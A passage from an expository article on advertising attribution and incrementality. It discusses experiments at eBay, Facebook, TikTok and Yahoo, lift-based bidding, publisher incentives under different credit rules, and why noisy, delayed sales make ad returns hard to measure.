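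Blake and colleagues compared the return on the ads according to this experiment with the return that ordinary statistical methods would have given:

| Method | Revenue per dollar of ads | Return on investment |
|---|---|---|
| Regression of revenue on ad spending | $42.73 | 4,173% |
| Same regression, allowing for region and date | $17.32 | 1,632% |
| Experiment | $0.37 | −63% |

The regressions are misleading because eBay paid for each click. When more people wanted to shop on eBay, more of them searched, clicked and bought, so spending and revenue rose together whether or not the ads had any effect. Controlling for region and date removes lasting differences between cities and nationwide swings in demand, but not a temporary rise in demand in one city.

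The 95 percent confidence interval for the experimental return runs from −124 to −3 percent. It includes −100 percent, which would mean the ads brought in nothing, and only narrowly excludes breaking even. The interval also treats eBay's ad spending as known. Because the company kept its figures confidential, the researchers used a public estimate of $51 million a year, extrapolated from a single month. If eBay had spent less than about $19 million for the same effect on sales, the ads would have paid for themselves. The experiment measured only short-term returns, but Blake and colleagues doubt that long-term returns were large, since most of the money was spent on people who already knew the site well.

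eBay's ads brought in new users and increased purchases by people who had bought only once or twice in the previous year. More frequent buyers showed no detectable response, but they accounted for most of the ad spending. Even customers who bought more than 50 times a year clicked a paid ad before about 4 percent of their purchases.

Measuring clicks in the experiment would have hidden the problem. For every 100 paid clicks that disappeared, eBay lost about 58 clicks in total, so the ads had caused more than half of the paid clicks. But shoppers often go back and forth between a search engine and eBay several times in one session, so eBay can lose one of those visits without losing the purchase.

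Few firms changed their habits in response to press coverage of the results in March 2013. In *Firms' Reactions to Public Information on Business Practices*, Rao and Simonov (2018) examined five years of bids on Bing and estimated that 11 percent of firms in eBay's position, with no rivals regularly advertising on their names, stopped buying ads on those names. For firms in that position, a simple measure suggested that a brand's ad raised its chance of getting a click by 40 percentage points, but the real gain was 1.4 points. Many firms had varied their advertising sharply enough to work this out from their own records, but firms whose ads had smaller effects were no more likely to stop buying them. Rao and Simonov suggest that marketing managers may be reluctant to report that they have been wasting money.

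### Whether better data can replace an experiment

eBay's regressions allowed for little more than region and date, and Facebook has far more information about its users. To see whether it is enough, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, used 663 experiments that advertisers ran on Facebook in the United States between November 2019 and March 2020. In each, Facebook randomly chose part of the target audience as a control group. Whenever the advertiser's ad won an auction to appear before someone in that group, Facebook showed the runner-up instead, which is what the person would have seen if the campaign had not existed.

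Gordon and colleagues first measured the true lift, then set the control groups aside as if the advertisers had never run an experiment. In the median campaign, 77 percent of the remaining users had seen the ad. The others hadn't, for example because they rarely visited Facebook or because other advertisers had outbid this one. The researchers tried to make these two groups comparable using more than 5,000 facts about each user, including age, interests, past dealings with the advertiser and Facebook's estimate of how likely the user was to respond.

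They used two methods. *Propensity score matching* compares people who had a similar estimated chance of seeing the ad. *Double machine learning* trains one model to predict who sees the ad and another to predict who buys, and then measures how far the unexplained part of exposure goes together with the unexplained part of buying. The median lifts were:

| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
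|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a product page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a shopping cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Both methods usually came closer to the truth than a plain comparison of people who had and hadn't seen the ad. But an advertiser could not correct the estimates by dividing them all by three or four, because the errors varied too much between campaigns. For final steps in campaigns with a true lift of about 4 percent, the median estimate from double machine learning was −7 percent.

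More facts about users did not solve the problem because Facebook holds an auction each time it has space for an ad, and its predictions about each user change continually. Most of the researchers' data described users as of the Sunday before a campaign began. Suppose two women have identical records that Sunday, and on Wednesday one of them starts planning a camping trip and reads about tents. The system raises its estimate that she will buy a tent and shows her an ad for one, while the other woman sees something else. If only the first woman then buys a tent, the ad appears to be the cause because Sunday's data doesn't include her camping plans.

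To correct for this, the researchers would have needed the information that went into each auction, including rival advertisers' bids. Platforms typically don't keep it because there is so much of it. Facebook probably runs billions of auctions a day, each with hundreds of data points. Gordon and colleagues therefore call the failure more of a "data problem" than a "model problem." They cite one researcher who built his own bidding system, kept detailed records of its bids and recovered the result of an experiment without using the control group. That supports their diagnosis, but it doesn't show that the approach would work on a platform as complicated as Facebook.

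The errors were largest in *remarketing* campaigns, which show ads to people who have already dealt with the advertiser. They were smaller when few people would have acted without the ad. If nobody would have bought without it, the ad caused every purchase by people who saw it, so none of its credit is false.

### TikTok's new users

The gap remains large in recent systems. *Attributed, But Not Incremental*, which engineers at TikTok published in June 2026, compares the number of new users credited to the company's paid ads with the number the ads brought in. Across 18 rounds of experiments in up to eight markets, attribution gave the ads far too much credit. TikTok keeps the overall figure confidential but shows eight comparisons from two markets. In these, attribution overstated the number of new users the ads brought in by 179 to 334 percent, which means that 64 to 77 percent of the credited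 users would have joined anyway.

The engineers use these experiments to correct TikTok's daily attribution figures. Each experiment measures how many new users an advertising channel caused over a limited period. The engineers train a regression model on these results to predict the number for every channel and day. The model uses the calendar, the state of the campaigns and signals that track the natural growth in users without responding directly to changes in ad spending. If attribution credits a channel with 1,000 new users on some day and the model predicts that the ads caused 300, the non-incremental share is

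$$C=1-\frac{300}{1000}=70\%$$

The software then divides the 700 surplus users among the channel's campaigns, devices and placements. The parts must add up to 700, and no campaign can lose more users than attribution gave it. This division is bookkeeping because no experiment has measured each campaign's effect, so the results for individual campaigns are less reliable than the total for the channel.

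The engineers tested the method by using earlier experiments to predict the results of later ones. The method reduced the average error by 91 percent, and its errors in the eight comparisons ranged from −7 to 10 percent. They also tried a model that estimated who would have joined without an ad, device by device, but did not use experiments to set the overall scale. Its errors ranged from −75 to 58 percent, much like the uneven results at Facebook.

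After TikTok's staff began using the corrected figures to move money between channels, the measured non-incremental share dropped by about 15 percentage points. But TikTok did not randomly assign some markets to keep using the old figures, so seasonal or product changes could explain part of the drop. The successful predictions are better evidence that the correction works.

### Sales and installs that attribution misses

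In *Online ads and offline sales*, Lewis and Reiley (2014) estimate that Yahoo ads profitably raised purchases by 5 percent in an experiment with a retailer. Only 7 percent of that increase occurred online, so even a perfect count of online sales would have missed the rest, which occurred in physical stores. In a later experiment with the same retailer, 84 percent of the increase occurred offline, according to INFORMS's *Over 80% of online ad effect is on offline sales*. One of the researchers warned that a retailer who looked only at online sales could spend too little on online ads.

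Attribution can also miss people whom an ad reaches indirectly. Ju, Zhao and Aral (2025), in *Advertising Spillovers in Mobile Apps*, studied six free games from a developer that stopped nearly all its advertising for 24 days. If the ads had mainly been credited with installs that would have happened anyway, *organic installs*, the ones that don't follow a click on an ad, should have risen. Instead they fell by 20 to 30 percent. Ju and colleagues think this happened because app stores rank games by recent installs. When the ads stopped, the games' chart positions became two to three times worse, so fewer people came across them while browsing.

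The size of this effect is uncertain. The developer stopped advertising all the games at once, which left no comparison group. It had also spent unusually heavily in the preceding weeks, which probably made the drop look larger. Ju and colleagues also used daily changes in spending over 500 days. They estimate that $100 of ads was associated with 32.3 credited installs and 2.2 organic ones, which would mean that attribution undercounts the installs from ads by about 6 percent. But the organic estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero ($p=0.51$). This also weakens their argument that ads increase organic installs by improving chart rankings. They support it partly by showing that the link between spending and organic installs vanishes once they control for chart position, but there was no clear link before they did so. The evidence that advertising improves chart positions is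 much stronger.

An ordinary holdout experiment would miss this kind of effect. If ads shown to half the users push a game up the chart, the other half also see it ranked higher. Organic installs then rise in both groups, so the difference between the groups leaves out that increase. If TikTok's experiments split users within a market, they could have the same flaw, in which case attribution would overstate the effect of its ads by somewhat less than the experiments suggest.

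The eBay results are also extreme because nearly everyone who searches for eBay means to go there. VoxEU's *An experiment to estimate the effectiveness of branded search ads* describes a similar test in 2015 at Edmunds.com, a US website about cars. The company stopped ads on searches for its own name in 105 of the 210 US media markets, chosen at random, and lost more than half of the visitors those ads had brought in. The researchers think the lost visitors probably went to competitors advertising on the same searches. Ju and colleagues cite two other studies in which unpaid links made up for about 37 percent of paid clicks.

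The effect of a brand's search ad depends heavily on whether rivals advertise on the brand's name. *Competition and Crowd-Out for Brand Keywords in Sponsored Search* reports experiments on Bing with thousands of brands. Where no rival advertised, the brand's own ad had an effect of only 1 to 4 percent, and less for larger brands. But where rivals advertised and the brand didn't, the rivals took 18 to 42 percent of the clicks. Simonov and Hill (2021), in *Competitive Advertising on Brand Search*, also found that rivals take roughly ten times as many clicks when the brand's own link is missing from the top paid position.

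A short test may miss some of this protection, because rivals need time to notice that a brand has stopped advertising. Rao and Simonov found that, for some brands, competitors were on average 8.4 percentage points more likely to advertise when the brand did not. But Blake and colleagues saw no such reaction after eBay stopped advertising.

Even so, attribution gave Edmunds.com's ads too much credit. It counted every click on them, but almost half of those visitors would have come to the site anyway.

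### When the count is too high or too low

Let $I$ be the number of outcomes that ads caused, $B$ the number that would have happened anyway but that attribution credits to the ads, and $M$ the number that the ads caused but attribution misses. The number of credited outcomes is $A=I+B-M$, so

$$\frac{A}{I}=1+\frac{B-M}{I}$$

The count is too high when $B$ is larger than $M$. The same amount of false credit also produces a larger ratio when the ads cause fewer outcomes, so the effects of the least effective ads can be the most exaggerated.

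| Ads | Outcome | Credited for each one caused |
|---|---|---|
| eBay, searches for its name | Clicks | About 67, but very imprecise |
| Brands on Bing with no rival ads | Clicks | About 29 |
| TikTok, eight comparisons | New users | 2.8 to 4.3 |
| Edmunds.com, searches for its name | Clicks | Less than 2 |
| eBay, other searches | Clicks | About 1.7 |
| Six mobile games | Installs | About 0.94, but imprecise |

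Credited outcomes are likely to overstate caused outcomes most when a well-known company advertises to people who are already looking for it, such as those searching for its name. Remarketing is likely to have the same problem, because it reaches people who have already shown an interest. The overstatement should be smaller for a less famous company with active competitors. Credited outcomes are most likely to be too low when people see an ad without clicking and buy later in a store, or when the ad's main benefit is a better position in a ranking that everyone sees.

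One company can make both kinds of error at once, and they may cancel out in the total. Suppose a shop's records credit 60 sales to search ads for its own name and 20 to banner ads, when the search ads caused 5 sales and the banners caused 75. The total of 80 is correct. But if the two kinds of ad cost the same, the search ads appear three times as productive as the banners, when the banners are really 15 times as productive.

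## How bidding algorithms respond to the credit they receive

A shop that overrates its search ads loses money only when someone uses the mistaken figures to make decisions, and bidding software uses such figures continually. When a person opens a web page or an app, the company that owns it, called the *publisher*, can auction the ad space within milliseconds. Advertisers often bid through a *demand-side platform*, a company whose software buys ad space for them. Under one common contract, the advertiser pays the platform a fixed price for every sale or other action that attribution credits to the platform. The platform pays publishers for each ad it shows, whether or not the ad leads to such an action.

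The platform then has a simple way to set its bid:

$$\text{bid}=p\times\text{price per action}$$

Here $p$ is the software's predicted chance that this person will act after seeing the ad. If $p$ is 4 percent and the advertiser pays $100 per action, showing the ad earns the platform $4 on average, so the platform bids $4. *Lift-Based Bidding in Ad Selection* (Xu, Shao and colleagues, 2016) describes this as the prevalent practice. Bidding the ad's full worth is the best strategy in auctions where the winner pays the second-highest bid. Most exchanges have since switched to auctions where winners pay their own bids, so platforms now bid somewhat less than the full worth, but people with a higher $p$ still attract higher bids.

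The formula leaves out what the person would have done without the ad. A parent who always buys Pampers has a high $p$ even if the ad has no effect. Xu and colleagues call this way of bidding "categorically suboptimal by design."

### A budget that follows credited sales

Suppose a company splits its budget equally between search ads for its own name and video ads aimed at strangers. For every $100 spent, the search ads are credited with 10 sales but caused only 1 of them, while the video ads are credited with 4 and caused 3. After each round, the software multiplies each channel's share of the budget by its credited sales per $100, then rescales the shares to add up to 100 percent.

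| Round | Budget share of search ads | Credited sales per $100 | Caused sales per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 71% | 8.3 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 86% | 9.2 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 94% | 9.6 | 1.1 |

The company's reports improve every round while its advertising gets worse. If the software had used caused sales instead, 96 percent of the budget would have gone to the video ads after three rounds, and caused sales would have risen to 2.9 per $100. But credited sales would have dropped from 7 to 4.2, and a manager who tracked only credited sales would probably have switched the software back to its old settings.

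The size of the exaggeration matters less here than how it varies between channels. Let $r$ be a channel's credited sales per $100 and $c$ its caused sales. Under this rule, one round changes the average number of caused sales by

$$\Delta\bar c=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(r,c)}{\bar r}$$

where the budget shares serve as weights. In the first round the covariance is −3 and the average credit is 7, so caused sales fall by 0.43. If attribution exaggerated every channel tenfold, the software would still move money in the right direction, because the channels with the most credit would also be the ones that caused the most sales.

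In one market in TikTok's experiments, reported in *Attributed, But Not Incremental*, attribution credited two channels with 3.1 and 3.0 new users for each one they caused. In the next round the figures were 2.8 and 3.3, so neither channel had a lasting advantage. In another market, the second channel had the advantage in both rounds. The figures were 3.1 and 4.3, then 3.2 and 3.6, so the second channel looked 38 percent better relative to the first than it should have, and then 11 percent better.

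Real budgets would usually shift less smoothly than in the example. Only so many people search for a company's name, which would eventually limit how many customers the search ads could be credited with. But a channel with 6 percent of the budget produces little evidence that could correct the mistake. Lewis and Wong recommend randomizing bids, mostly where the software's estimate of an ad's value is uncertain, so that it keeps collecting data on ads it would otherwise stop buying.

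### Bidding on the difference an ad makes

Xu and colleagues propose *lift-based bidding*, in which the bid is proportional to the increase in a person's chance of acting. They call the ordinary method *value-based bidding*. Their "lift" is the increase itself, $\Delta p$, and not a percentage of the baseline. In their example, an advertiser pays $100 per credited action, and the platform can bid for two people:

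| | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of acting with the ad | 4% | 2% |
| Chance of acting without it | 3% | 0.1% |
| Lift | 1 point | 1.9 points |
| Value-based bid | $4.00 | $2.00 |
| Lift-based bid | $2.00 | $3.80 |

If the highest rival bid for each person is $3.50, a value-based bidder shows the ad only to A, and the advertiser can expect 0.041 actions from the two people together. A lift-based bidder shows it only to B, which raises the expected total to 0.05. The advertiser's expected payment also drops from $4 to $2, so it pays about $105 instead of $400 for each action the ad causes.

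The platform has the opposite preference. It pays $3.50 for the ad space either way, so it expects to make 50 cents by showing the ad to A and to lose $1.50 by showing it to B.

Xu and colleagues prove that this conflict is general under some simplifying assumptions. Two platforms bid for the same advertiser with no other competitors, and the winner pays the loser's bid. One bids $gp$ for each person and the other bids $h\Delta p$. The lift-based bidder therefore wins the people for whom $\Delta p/p$ is greater than $g/h$, and the value-based bidder wins the rest. Suppose the multipliers are such that both platforms earn the same number of credited actions, $K$. Then

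$$\text{actions caused by value-based bidder}<\frac{g}{h}K<\text{actions caused by lift-based bidder}$$

The advertiser pays both platforms the same amount and gets more from the lift-based one. But the lift-based platform pays its value-based rival's bid of $gp$ for each person it wins, or $g$ per credited action. The value-based platform pays $h\Delta p$, which is less than $gp$ for everyone it wins, so its cost per credited action is below $g$.

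### The test at Yahoo

To test this on real campaigns, the researchers randomly divided users of Yahoo's demand-side platform into three equal groups. The first group saw none of the campaign's ads from the platform, a value-based bidder bought ads for the second, and a lift-based bidder bought ads for the third. Each of the five participating advertisers gave the two bidders equal budgets for a week, and the researchers counted actions for three weeks from the start of the campaign.

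To estimate lift, the researchers trained a model on randomly chosen moments in users' histories, including those of people who had seen no ads. For each auction, the model predicted the chance of an action with the user's current ad count and with one more ad, and the bidder used the difference as its estimate of lift. Ad exposure in the training data was not randomized, so the predictions could have the same biases as the regressions at eBay and Facebook. Those biases don't undermine the comparison between the groups, which were assigned at random.

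| Advertiser | Actions credited to each bidder | Caused by value-based bidder | Caused by lift-based bidder | Extra cost of ad space for lift-based bidder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 72 | 184 | 7.7% |
| 2 | 80 | 73 | 157 | 37.8% |
| 3 | 240 | 39 | 71 | 1.2% |
| 4 | 200 | 124 | 579 | 3.1% |
| 5 | 500 | 1,098 | 2,681 | 21.8% |

The credited totals match because both bidders spent the same budget at the same price per action. An advertiser comparing these totals would have had no reason to prefer either bidder, though the lift-based one caused more actions in all five campaigns. Yahoo would have earned the same revenue from both but paid more for ad space under lift-based bidding. The lift-based bidder paid less per ad because it avoided people many rivals bid for, but it needed more ads to earn the same credit.

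The lift-based bidder's ad space cost more, but it still caused 1.6 to 4.5 times as many actions per dollar of ad space. An advertiser could therefore have compensated the platform and still benefited.

This was a small pilot from around 2015, and the researchers, mostly at Yahoo, reported no confidence intervals. Treating actions as independent gives a rough standard error of about 39 for the first advertiser's gap of 112 between the two bidders, and 55 for the third advertiser's gap of 32. The third advertiser's result could easily be chance, and the second's is borderline. The gaps of 455 and 1,583 for the last two advertisers are many times their standard errors, although the true uncertainty is larger if some people acted repeatedly. The test supports the claim that lift-based bidding can cause more actions, but five campaigns are too few to estimate the typical gain.

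### Later lift-bidding systems

When bidding software learns from the ads it bought, its data includes too many of the people it used to bid high for. *Unbiased Lift-based Bidding System* (Moriwaki, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2020) corrects for this by giving more weight to people who were unlikely to see the number of ads they saw. Someone who had a one-in-ten chance of seeing exactly three ads, and saw three, counts ten times.

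A June 2020 test at CyberAgent, a Japanese advertising company, compared the system with the usual bidder on a campaign for an electronics retailer. The system reached 71 percent more of its users with at least one ad but earned 46 percent fewer clicks per user. Visits to the retailer's stores were 0.9 percent higher, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

The researchers also reported that each visit cost 30 percent as much, but this figure seems to include visits that would have happened anyway. By that measure, a bidder that bought no ads would have a cost per visit of zero. The lower cost shows that the system spent less without a detectable loss of visits, but it doesn't show that the ads brought in more people.

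A platform that charges per click would not want to lose 46 percent of its clicks. In *A Real-World Implementation of Unbiased Lift-based Bidding System*, Moriwaki, Hayakawa and colleagues (2022) therefore set the bid by multiplying the predicted chance of a click, the price per click, and the person's predicted lift relative to the average. The system bids most for people who are likely both to click and to change their behavior.

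They tested three versions against the usual bidder and a group that saw no ads in a week-long department store campaign, with about 267,000 people in each group. The three versions had click rates at least as high as the usual bidder's, and the platform spent a smaller share of its revenue on ad space. Their reported cost per extra store visit was 2.1 to 2.4 percent of the usual bidder's.

Most of that improvement comes from how the researchers set up the comparison. The lift-based bidders had a tenth of the usual bidder's budget, which accounts for a factor of ten. The remaining factor of four to five comes from the difference in visits, which exceeded the no-ad group's by 1.5 to 1.8 percent with the lift-based bidders and by 0.4 percent with the usual bidder. Each group's average had a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so none differed clearly from the no-ad group. A bidder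 with little money can also choose the cheapest ad space, which may explain part of the benefit to the platform.

*Budget-Constrained Causal Bandits* (2026) points out that several recent works still use the older objective, which tells the software to maximize conversions among people who see the ads. This score includes purchases those people would have made without the ads, so the software can raise it by picking people who were already going to buy.

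A sale doesn't show how much an ad contributed to it, so bidding software has to estimate the ad's effect and the price needed to win the auction at the same time. *Learning to Bid with Unknown Private Values in Budget-Constrained First-Price Auctions* (2026) addresses this problem. Earlier models of bidding under a budget assume that the software is given the ad's value either before it bids or after it wins.

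### Publishers who know more than advertisers

So far the bidder has chosen whom to reach, but publishers also choose which ads to show. They don't have to accept the highest bid, and they often know things about their visitors that advertisers don't. Berman (2016), in *Beyond the Last Touch*, identified two ways publishers can exploit this: they can claim credit for purchases people were going to make anyway, or free-ride on other publishers' ads.

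*Attribution and Compensation Design in Online Advertising* (Huang, 2024) gives an example of how attribution rewards the first of these. A publisher has two equally large groups of visitors. Everyone in group A will buy with or without the ad. Half of group B will buy if they see the ad, and none will buy without it. The advertiser can't tell the groups apart, so it makes a single bid for both. It credits each sale to the last ad the buyer saw, and its bid next period will be $4 multiplied by the share of viewers who bought.

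| Who sees the ad | Share of viewers who buy | Next bid | Sales caused per 100 ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only group A | 100% | $4 | 0 |
| Both groups | 75% | $3 | 25 |
| Only group B | 50% | $2 | 50 |

The publisher gets the highest future bid by showing ads only to people who would buy anyway, so the ads accomplish nothing. The advertiser's software raises its bid because every viewer bought. It calculates the purchase rate correctly, but only from viewers the publisher chose.

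Huang extends this to a model in which publishers weigh the current payment against the effect on future bids. In the long run, an attribution rule works like a contract that pays publishers partly for each ad and partly for each credited sale. This lets analysts compare rules by what each one effectively pays for.

To estimate the model, Huang ran a seven-day experiment in 2023 with an online service provider, bidding for space from two large publishers. The data cover 117,905 people who visited both. Half the bids were high enough to win almost every auction, which revealed the lowest price that would have won. Huang treats that price as the publisher's *opportunity cost*, or what the publisher gives up by not using the space for something else. The other bids were random amounts between zero and the high bid, so chance helped determine whether a person saw both ads, one or neither.

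Purchases were too rare to analyze, so Huang counted visits to the advertiser's site. Among people who went to publisher 1 first, 0.59 percent of those who saw both ads visited the site, compared with about 0.2 percent of those who saw only one.

The two publishers' costs of reaching a given person had a correlation of 0.24, so someone who was cheap for one to reach was somewhat more likely to be cheap for the other. In Huang's model, the advertiser therefore does best to pay a publisher only when a person saw the ad there and nowhere else, and then visited the site. If both publishers showed the ad, it probably cost them little, and the advertiser can save its money for people who are harder to reach.

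Huang then simulated each payment rule with the same budget and its most profitable settings:

| Payment rule | Simulated return on investment |
|---|---|
| Pay only when one publisher showed the ad | 147% |
| Credit the first publisher | 123% |
| Credit the last publisher | 121% |
| Divide credit equally | 110% |
| Shapley credit | 110% |
| Causal credit | 110% |
| Pay for each ad | 109% |
| Pay every publisher involved in a conversion | 105% |

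The best rule returns roughly 20 to 40 percent more than the others. *Causal credit* gives a publisher the difference between the conversion rate with its ad and the rate without it. *Shapley credit* averages that difference over the possible combinations of other publishers' ads. Both are designed to measure each publisher's contribution more closely than a rule that credits the last publisher, yet both produced lower returns.

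Causal and Shapley credit did worse because an accurate measure of past contributions can still be a poor way to pay for future ones. They reward both publishers for people who were probably cheap to reach, while last-touch credit rewards only one. Causal credit can also exceed the total to be shared. Among people who went to publisher 1 first and saw both ads, the two ads would get credit for site visits by 0.40 and 0.38 percent, which together is about a third more than the visits that occurred.

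This ranking is less certain than the example with two groups might suggest. None of the 5,740 people who saw neither ad visited the advertiser's site, so the experiment included hardly anybody like group A and could not show publishers exploiting such people. Huang's bids also didn't respond to results, so publishers had no reason to change their behavior. The publishers' reactions come from the simulation, which assumes that they know each person's browsing path and respond as profitably as they can.

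Other assumptions can reverse the ranking. The 2018 version of *Beyond the Last Touch* finds that Shapley credit earns advertisers more than last-touch credit does. Huang also considers a case where a low cost at one publisher usually means a high cost at the others, and costs are unrelated to conversion rates. Huang shows that the best rule in that case pays only when every publisher showed the ad.

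### Bad measurements and conflicting interests

The company with the search and video ads could have misspent its budget without a dishonest partner. Even if it had owned the software and wanted only extra sales, the budget would still have moved toward the search ads. TikTok's attribution figures posed a similar problem, since TikTok was using them to spend its own money on its own growth. In such cases, the people in charge have good reason to use a better estimate once they have one, as TikTok's staff did.

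A demand-side platform paid per credited action would earn more by showing the ad to person A than to person B, even if it had perfect knowledge of both. Frick, Belo and Telang (2023), in *Incentive Misalignments in Programmatic Advertising*, likewise observe that advertisers want to reach people who respond to ads, while ad platforms usually profit from finding people with a high overall chance of buying. An advertiser could check for this by giving its platform reliable lift estimates without changing how it pays. If the platform still spends the money on people like A, better predictions won't help.

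Xu and colleagues propose paying platforms in proportion to lift. If the advertiser in their example paid $200 for each action the platform caused, showing the ad would be worth $2 for A and $3.80 for B. The platform would win B for $3.50 and expect to make 30 cents. The advertiser would pay twice its original price per action, but only half of the $400 it had been spending for each action the platform caused.

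Lift-based bidding is difficult to put into a contract. Moriwaki and colleagues point out that the two sides would have to agree on an estimate of lift because, unlike clicks, it can't be observed. The textbook *Display Advertising with Real-Time Bidding (RTB) and Behavioural Targeting* (2016) predicts that lift-based bidding will spread only if advertisers adopt multi-touch attribution, which divides credit among several ads. But multi-touch attribution can still credit ads for results they didn't cause.

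Platforms may also supply the records that determine their pay. *Beyond Last-Click* (2025) proves that under last-click attribution, honest reporting is not always a platform's best strategy. It proposes basing each platform's credit only on what the other platforms report, so that no platform can raise its own credit by misreporting.

Publishers use software that adjusts the bids they receive to maximize long-term revenue, and Huang notes that this software can produce the same behavior by itself, without anyone planning a deception. It only has to detect that showing an ad to certain visitors leads to higher bids later. The advertiser's software raises its bids for publishers with high conversion rates, so it would reward the publisher's software for finding people who were about to buy.

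## Outcomes that are noisy or arrive late

Suppose a shop pays its platform only for sales the ads caused, and its records include every purchase, online and in stores. Its software still has to work out which ads cause sales, which takes far longer than finding out which ads get clicks. The outcomes a business cares about most are often rare and large, such as the sale of a car or a new bank customer, and they may come weeks after whatever prompted them, so even a complete record of them can contain very little information about any one ad.

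### What 25 experiments could detect

Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analyzed 25 Yahoo experiments on ads that had cost large US retailers and financial firms $2.8 million. The median campaign reached over a million people. The experiments were randomized, and those for retailers included purchases in stores. But the standard deviation of a customer's spending was typically ten times the mean, and the median confidence interval for the return on investment was over 100 percentage points wide, according to the published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015). An interval that wide can include both a loss of nearly 50 percent and a profit of nearly 50 percent.

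Lewis and Rao show why with a typical retail campaign. The ads cost 14 cents per person, the retailer keeps half of each sale as gross profit, and the average person spends $7 during the two weeks of the campaign. A return of 25 percent requires 17.5 cents of extra profit per person, which means 35 cents of extra sales. With $N$ people in each group, the expected $t$-statistic is

$$t=\sqrt{\frac N2}\cdot\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}$$

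where $\Delta$ is the effect on average sales and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a person's spending, here $75. The $t$-statistic is the size of the effect measured in standard errors. With a million people in each group,

$$t=\sqrt{500{,}000}\times\frac{0.35}{75}=3.3$$

and the test would detect the effect about 95 percent of the time. With 100,000 people in each group, $t$ drops to 1.04, and the test would miss this healthy campaign 74 percent of the time.

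That calculation only tests whether the ads had any effect. The campaign breaks even at 28 cents of extra sales, so to decide whether the ads are worth buying, the retailer has to distinguish 35 cents from 28. Because that 7-cent difference is a fifth of the full effect, detecting it takes 25 times as many people. Reaching a $t$ of 3 requires about 20.7 million people per group, compared with about 830,000 for the full 35 cents. Over two weeks, the larger test would use about 83 million person-weeks. Lewis and Rao conclude that an informative experiment typically needs more than 10 million person-weeks.

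Ten of the 25 experiments were large enough to tell a campaign that broke even from one that had no effect. Three could tell a 50 percent return from breaking even, but none could tell a 10 percent return from breaking even. To do that, the most powerful experiment would have had to be seven times as large, the median retail experiment 61 times as large, and the median experiment by a financial firm 1,241 times as large. The financial firms valued a new account at about $1,000, but only about one person in a thousand opened one.

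A bigger campaign doesn't necessarily make returns easier to measure. Lewis and Rao imagine that a company could randomize a Super Bowl commercial viewer by viewer. If the company had a generous advertising budget of 5 percent of revenue, it would need at least $2.1 billion in revenue to afford the ad. But if it keeps half of each sale as gross profit and its revenue is above about $3.5 billion, its ordinary sales would vary too much for it to tell a 10 percent return from breaking even.

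Lewis and Rao found that otherwise similar firms in the same industry spent vastly different amounts on advertising. If these firms could see what their ads earned, they would probably settle on similar budgets. The results may not apply to small firms or new products, because a profitable ad stands out more when baseline sales are lower.

### Why software learns about clicks first

Telling a click rate of 0.5 percent from one of 0.6 percent takes about 98,000 people per group, again for a $t$ of 3. That is enough because the second rate is 20 percent higher than the first. If the two rates differed by only 5 percent, the test would need about 1.5 million people per group, more than it takes to detect a 5 percent rise in sales. Clicks need the larger test because they vary more relative to their mean. At a rate of 0.5 percent, the standard deviation of a person's clicks is 14 times the mean,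 compared with 11 times for spending in the retail example.

Clicks are easier to learn from than spending because every click on an ad depends on the ad, and one ad can easily get 20 percent more clicks than another. The average customer spends $7, mostly for reasons unrelated to the ad, and a profitable campaign changes that amount by only 5 percent.

A sensible learner gives more weight to clearer evidence. Suppose software compares two ads and starts out assuming that they are equally good. If $\tau$ is the standard deviation of true differences between ads, $s$ is the standard error of the measured difference, and both follow bell curves, the best estimate is

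$$\text{estimate}=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}\times\text{measured difference}$$

Let $\tau$ be 0.1 percentage points for click rates and 35 cents for sales per person. The fraction in front then depends on how many people have seen each ad:

| People shown each ad | Weight on the click data | Weight on the sales data |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 48% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 90% | 52% |
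| 1,000,000 | 99% | 92% |

Now suppose one ad gets 0.1 points more clicks and a second brings in 35 cents more per person, and the shop has set its score so that the two advantages count equally. After 10,000 people have seen each ad, the software will on average rate the click advantage almost five times as highly as the sales advantage. If it then moves money toward the first ad, fewer people see the second, and the sales estimate improves even more slowly.

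The two weights would converge with enough data, but advertisers keep replacing their ads so that people don't tire of them, and each new ad starts again near the top of the table. A company learns so little about sales from one campaign that, in Lewis and Rao's words, updating its beliefs afterward "would essentially return the prior."

Relying on clicks can still be the right decision. With 100,000 people per ad, a direct comparison of sales is unbiased but has a standard error of 34 cents. Suppose an estimate based on clicks has a bias of 20 cents and a standard error of 5 cents. Expected squared error is squared bias plus variance, so the typical error of the click-based estimate is about 21 cents, and the shop should use it. Beyond about 265,000 people per ad, the direct comparison becomes more accurate.

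*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports similar advice from a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The experts said that the larger an experiment is, the more it can rely on measures that are less sensitive but closer to the real goal. They also cared more about making good decisions than about getting unbiased estimates. At two organizations, a biased prediction of long-term results had mostly led to the same launch decisions as the actual results.

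However, repeated decisions average out noise but not bias. Over 100 independent comparisons, the average error in the sales data shrinks to about 3 cents. If the click estimate always favors the same kind of ad by 20 cents, its average error stays at 20 cents. A bidding system that makes the best choice it can each time with limited data can therefore drift steadily in one direction.

### Sales that come after the window closes

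Noise also encourages people to stop measuring early. Lewis and Rao show that, as a rule of thumb, adding another week of data makes an experiment less able to detect an ad's effect if that week's effect is less than half the average of the earlier weeks. Suppose an ad raises sales by 5 percent in the first week, 2 percent in the second and 1.5 percent in the third. Including the third week would add about a fifth to the measured benefit but increase the noise by a larger proportion, so an analyst who wants the clearest result would leave that week out.

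Attribution rules also set a time limit, which can reverse the ranking of two ads. Suppose one ad persuades 2 percent of the people who click it to buy, after an average of one day, and another persuades 3 percent, after an average of 30 days. If the delays follow an exponential distribution, in which a sale that hasn't happened yet is equally likely to happen on any given day, a window of $w$ days records a share $p(1-e^{-w/m})$ of clicks as sales, where $p$ is the true rate and $m$ is the average delay.

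| Credit window | Fast ad (true rate 2%) | Slow ad (true rate 3%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.3% | 0.1% |
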